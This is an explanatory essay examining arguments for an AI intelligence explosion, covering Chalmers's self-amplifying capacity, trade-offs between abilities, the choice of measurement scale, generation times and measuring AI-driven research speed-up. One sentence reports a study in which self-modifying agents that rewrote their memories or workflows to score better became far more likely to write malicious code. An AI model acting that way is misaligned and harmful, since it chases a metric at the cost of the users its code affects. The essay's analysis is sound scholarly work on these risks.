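*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay Fodor published in 2018, argues that a later version of the argument, in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom says that a machine more intelligent than people would be better at building AI, because building AI is one of the things people use intelligence for. Here "intelligence" means the whole range of human mental abilities. He then says that the machine's intelligence would grow in proportion to its current level, which treats intelligence as a single number.

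Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the formula that uses this number. If I is intelligence, O the design effort that goes into raising it, and R the difficulty of raising it further, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}.$$

If the optimization power applied to a system (O) is proportional to its intelligence (I), and the difficulty of improving it (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also falls in proportion to 1/I, growth is hyperbolic, and I reaches infinity in a finite time.

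Fodor presents this as a dilemma for Bostrom. If intelligence is a mixture of separate abilities, there is no single quantity I to put into the equation. A system might have to improve many abilities, in the right balance, to get better at building AI. If intelligence is a single number, like an IQ score, the equation makes sense, but a system with a high score might be useless at building AI.

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea but still finds a similar slip in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, saying that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. The example is therefore about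 design ability rather than general intelligence, and even then it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas.

Results from self-modifying agents give this objection some support. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, an agent's own score only weakly predicted its clade metaproductivity. But those experiments compared similar agents that used the same language models, and larger differences in general ability may matter more. STOP, for example, improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. So the proportionality thesis could hold for large differences in ability even if it fails for small ones. The thesis needs evidence, because the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't guarantee it.

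### One capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers anticipated the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and he restated the argument without it. The new version needs only a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. It makes three assumptions:

- People can create a system with more of G than they have themselves.
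- Any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- H can reach any level if G rises far enough.

Let δ be the ratio of the first machine's G to that of its human designers. The first machine has δ times as much G as they do, so the best system it can create has at least δ times as much G as the best system they can create. The first machine is itself one of the systems they can create, so it can make a second machine with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to every later machine. After n generations,

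$$G_n\ge\delta^n G_0.$$

This answers part of Fodor's dilemma. The equation needs one number that feeds back on itself, but that number doesn't have to measure intelligence as a whole.

The conditions on G alone are easy to meet. If the π program's number of random points counts as a capacity, that capacity amplifies itself, rising from 1,000 to about a billion after 20 runs. This is not an intelligence explosion, because the program gets better only at estimating π. The important assumption is therefore the one that connects G to H.

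Chalmers calls the strength of such connections a "substantive open question". He thinks design ability is more plausibly linked to the capacity to do science than to the capacity to be happy. He also weakens the requirement in two ways. The link has to hold for only one type of system, which designers could then keep building. And G need not raise H in the designer, as long as it raises the ability to create other systems that have H, as when an unhappy designer builds happy machines.

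H can also rise very slowly as G grows. Suppose H rises by one unit each time G grows tenfold. H then has no upper limit, as the third assumption requires, but G must grow a millionfold to raise H by six units.

A pluralist can repeat the original objection about G itself, since programming ability includes finding errors, planning large programs and writing fast code, and two systems may rank differently on each. Chalmers could reply that G can be any quantity that amplifies itself and increases H as it grows, even if it isn't programming ability as people ordinarily understand it. This makes the argument harder to refute, because a critic would have to rule out every possible G, but also harder to support, because a defender has to find one that works.

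### Intelligence as a bundle of abilities

A different reply accepts that intelligence has many parts but denies that this matters. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence with strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, boxing and gripping. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but "strength" is still a useful word because people who are strong in one way are usually strong in others. If someone put steroids in a box with a very tight lid, only a strong person could open it, and that person could then become stronger. Such a "strength explosion" doesn't require strength to be a single thing.

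Scott Alexander claims that an intelligence explosion makes sense in the same way, but he doesn't claim to have shown that one will happen. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls the single quantity "a red herring" because an AI could improve several abilities at once.

This reply works if each version is at least as good as the one before at every ability and better at some. Any set of positive weights then ranks the versions in the same order, so nobody has to choose the weights. The hard case is a change that improves one ability but worsens another.

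Suppose a system has two abilities, coding and research judgement, and both scores start at 1. The table gives the coding score, then the judgement score, under three made-up rules:

- **Mutual gains:** in each generation, each ability rises by 20% of the other's score.
- **Trade-off, both needed:** coding rises by 20% of the judgement score, and judgement falls by 10% of the coding score.
- **Trade-off, coding enough:** coding rises by 20% of its own score, and judgement falls by 10% of its own score.

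| Generation | Mutual gains | Trade-off, both needed | Trade-off, coding enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.73, 1.73 | 1.54, 0.64 | 1.73, 0.73 |
| 6 | 2.99, 2.99 | 1.83, 0.15 | 2.99, 0.53 |

When the abilities improve each other, the bundle grows explosively without any single scale. When there is a trade-off between them and the system needs both to improve its coding, judgement falls to zero in the seventh generation and coding stops at about 1.86. The bundle reply fails in this case because each gain in coding uses up judgement that later gains need.

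When coding ability alone is enough to drive self-improvement, Chalmers's G grows explosively while judgement falls towards zero. If judgement is the H that people care about, his third assumption is false. Shao and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale, when agents that rewrote their memories or workflows to perform better became much more likely to write malicious code.

Even a single scale doesn't settle whether this series of versions is an intelligence explosion, because the answer depends on how the scale weights coding and judgement. Suppose someone multiplies the coding score raised to the power w by the judgement score raised to the power 1 − w. The combined score grows exponentially if w is above about 0.37 and shrinks towards zero if w is lower.

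Chalmers's point about creating other systems gives the defender a reply to some trade-offs. A system that is losing judgement as it improves at something else could build a second system that specialises in judgement and consult it. The two together could then have both abilities even if neither had both alone. This works only if the first system can still build a good specialist and recognise good advice, which may itself take judgement.

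### Why growth needs more than a ranking

A ranking alone doesn't show how fast versions are improving, even when each one clearly ranks above the last. The three measures below rank four versions in the same order.

| Version | A | log₂ A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

By the first measure the versions grow exponentially, by the second they improve in equal steps, and by the third they improve more and more slowly as they approach a limit of 1. Anyone who claims the growth is exponential has to justify using the first measure instead of the other two.

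Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, perhaps the logarithm of the first. He therefore limits it to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But he defines a superintelligent machine as one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. People would have to compare the sizes of those two gaps intuitively, and most people who are sure that a human is more intelligent than a mouse would struggle to say by how much.

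One of Thorstad's arguments against an explosion also depends on the measure. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The study measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. On the usual scale, every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten, so a series of programs rated 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength.

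Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are one. But he also asks them to explain why growth in intelligence, as they understand it, would bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. Better odds at chess don't obviously bring such gains. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad doubts that any notion of intelligence could make that true and still support the rest of the argument for runaway self-improvement.

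Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find also depends on the unit of progress. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose about 18-fold. But each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before. If the number doubled every two years, the transistors added per unit of research rose more than 100,000-fold. Research productivity therefore fell when measured in doublings but rose when measured in transistors added. Doublings are the right unit for Thorstad's purpose, because exponential growth means continuing to double. His other objections, such as physical limits on chips and stages of research that nobody can speed up, don't depend on how anyone measures intelligence.

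Some economic models avoid the problem by measuring something with a natural unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes one in which A is an AI's computational efficiency. Doubling A lets twice as many copies of an AI researcher run on the same computers, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. With a fixed amount of computing,

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last when β is 0.5, and about 15% more when β is 1.

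Using this clear unit narrows the conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Unlimited copies of a system might still do badly at work whose quality no program can check.

### How long each generation takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is a mathematical study of when repeated self-improvement could produce a "singularity", in which some measure of capability passes every finite level before a definite date. It contains no measurements of real systems. In the simplest equations, growth that is faster than exponential often leads to a singularity. But those equations treat improvement as continuous, while real systems improve in steps, because each version must exist before it can build the next.

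Let A be capability after n steps, and let T be the generation time, which is how long each step takes. A singularity then occurs if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty \quad\text{and}\quad A_n\to\infty.$$

A singularity requires infinitely many self-improvement steps in a finite time, and capability that eventually passes every limit. If every step takes at least a minute, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity however much each step adds.

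The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and there is no singularity even if each step multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth step adds only 1/n to capability.

Ray Solomonoff proposed an early example in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then work twice as fast on the new ones, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take just under four years, and then speed doubles every month. There is no singularity, but computers still become about 4,000 times faster each year.

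The condition on generation time depends only on clock time, so it is the same for every measure of intelligence. The condition on capability needs little more than a ranking. In the table of four versions, A and its logarithm both pass every limit if the series continues, so they give the same answer about whether there is a singularity, although they give different answers about whether growth is exponential. The third measure never passes 1, so it can't show a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if one can grow without limit only when the other does, and shows that similar measures always give the same answer about singularities.

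The same improvement can look dramatic on one measure and small on another if the measures aren't similar. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks fails about once in 10 tasks, and one that succeeds on 99% fails about once in 100. If the success rate then reaches 100%, it has risen by only one more point, but the number of tasks between failures has become infinite. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. It could become infinite for a system that succeeded at every task of the kind METR tests but still learned new skills more slowly than a person.

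*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a new way to print chips may take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed language model can take seconds, but according to the paper, gains from that alone will probably run out quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which works this way, took about four hours per round.

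Generation time also explains why the π program never runs away. Each run takes about twice as long as the last, so the number of points grows only in proportion to the program's total running time.

Growth can still be dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

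A company faces the same problem of choosing a measure when it tries to tell whether its AI is speeding up the company's research. Suppose designing a new model takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 50 running experiments and 10 deciding what to do next, and these stages don't overlap. The company then uses AI to write the code, and nothing else changes.

| Measure | AI writes 90% of the code, ten times as fast | AI writes all the code instantly |
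|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 100% |
| Speed-up in writing code | 5.3 times | infinite |
| Time for the whole project | 68 days | 60 days |
| Speed-up of the whole project | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

The project as a whole is less than twice as fast, though people reading a headline about the share of code would think AI had taken over the research. The infinite speed-up in the second column applies to coding and has little effect on the generation time. Thorstad describes the same kind of bottleneck in algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated and the rest couldn't change, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast.

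The time for the whole project comes closest to the generation time, but it leaves out how much better each new model is. If AI also chose better experiments, a 60-day project might produce twice the usual gain, and the speed-up would not reflect the larger gain. Comparing the two gains again requires a scale of capability.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. It also warns against reading too much into a short run of results. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, its growth would be faster than exponential. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points each month, the measure would still be finite on every future date. A few months of data can't show whether growth will run away, whatever scale is used, because that depends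 on how the whole series continues, including how far the generation time can fall.
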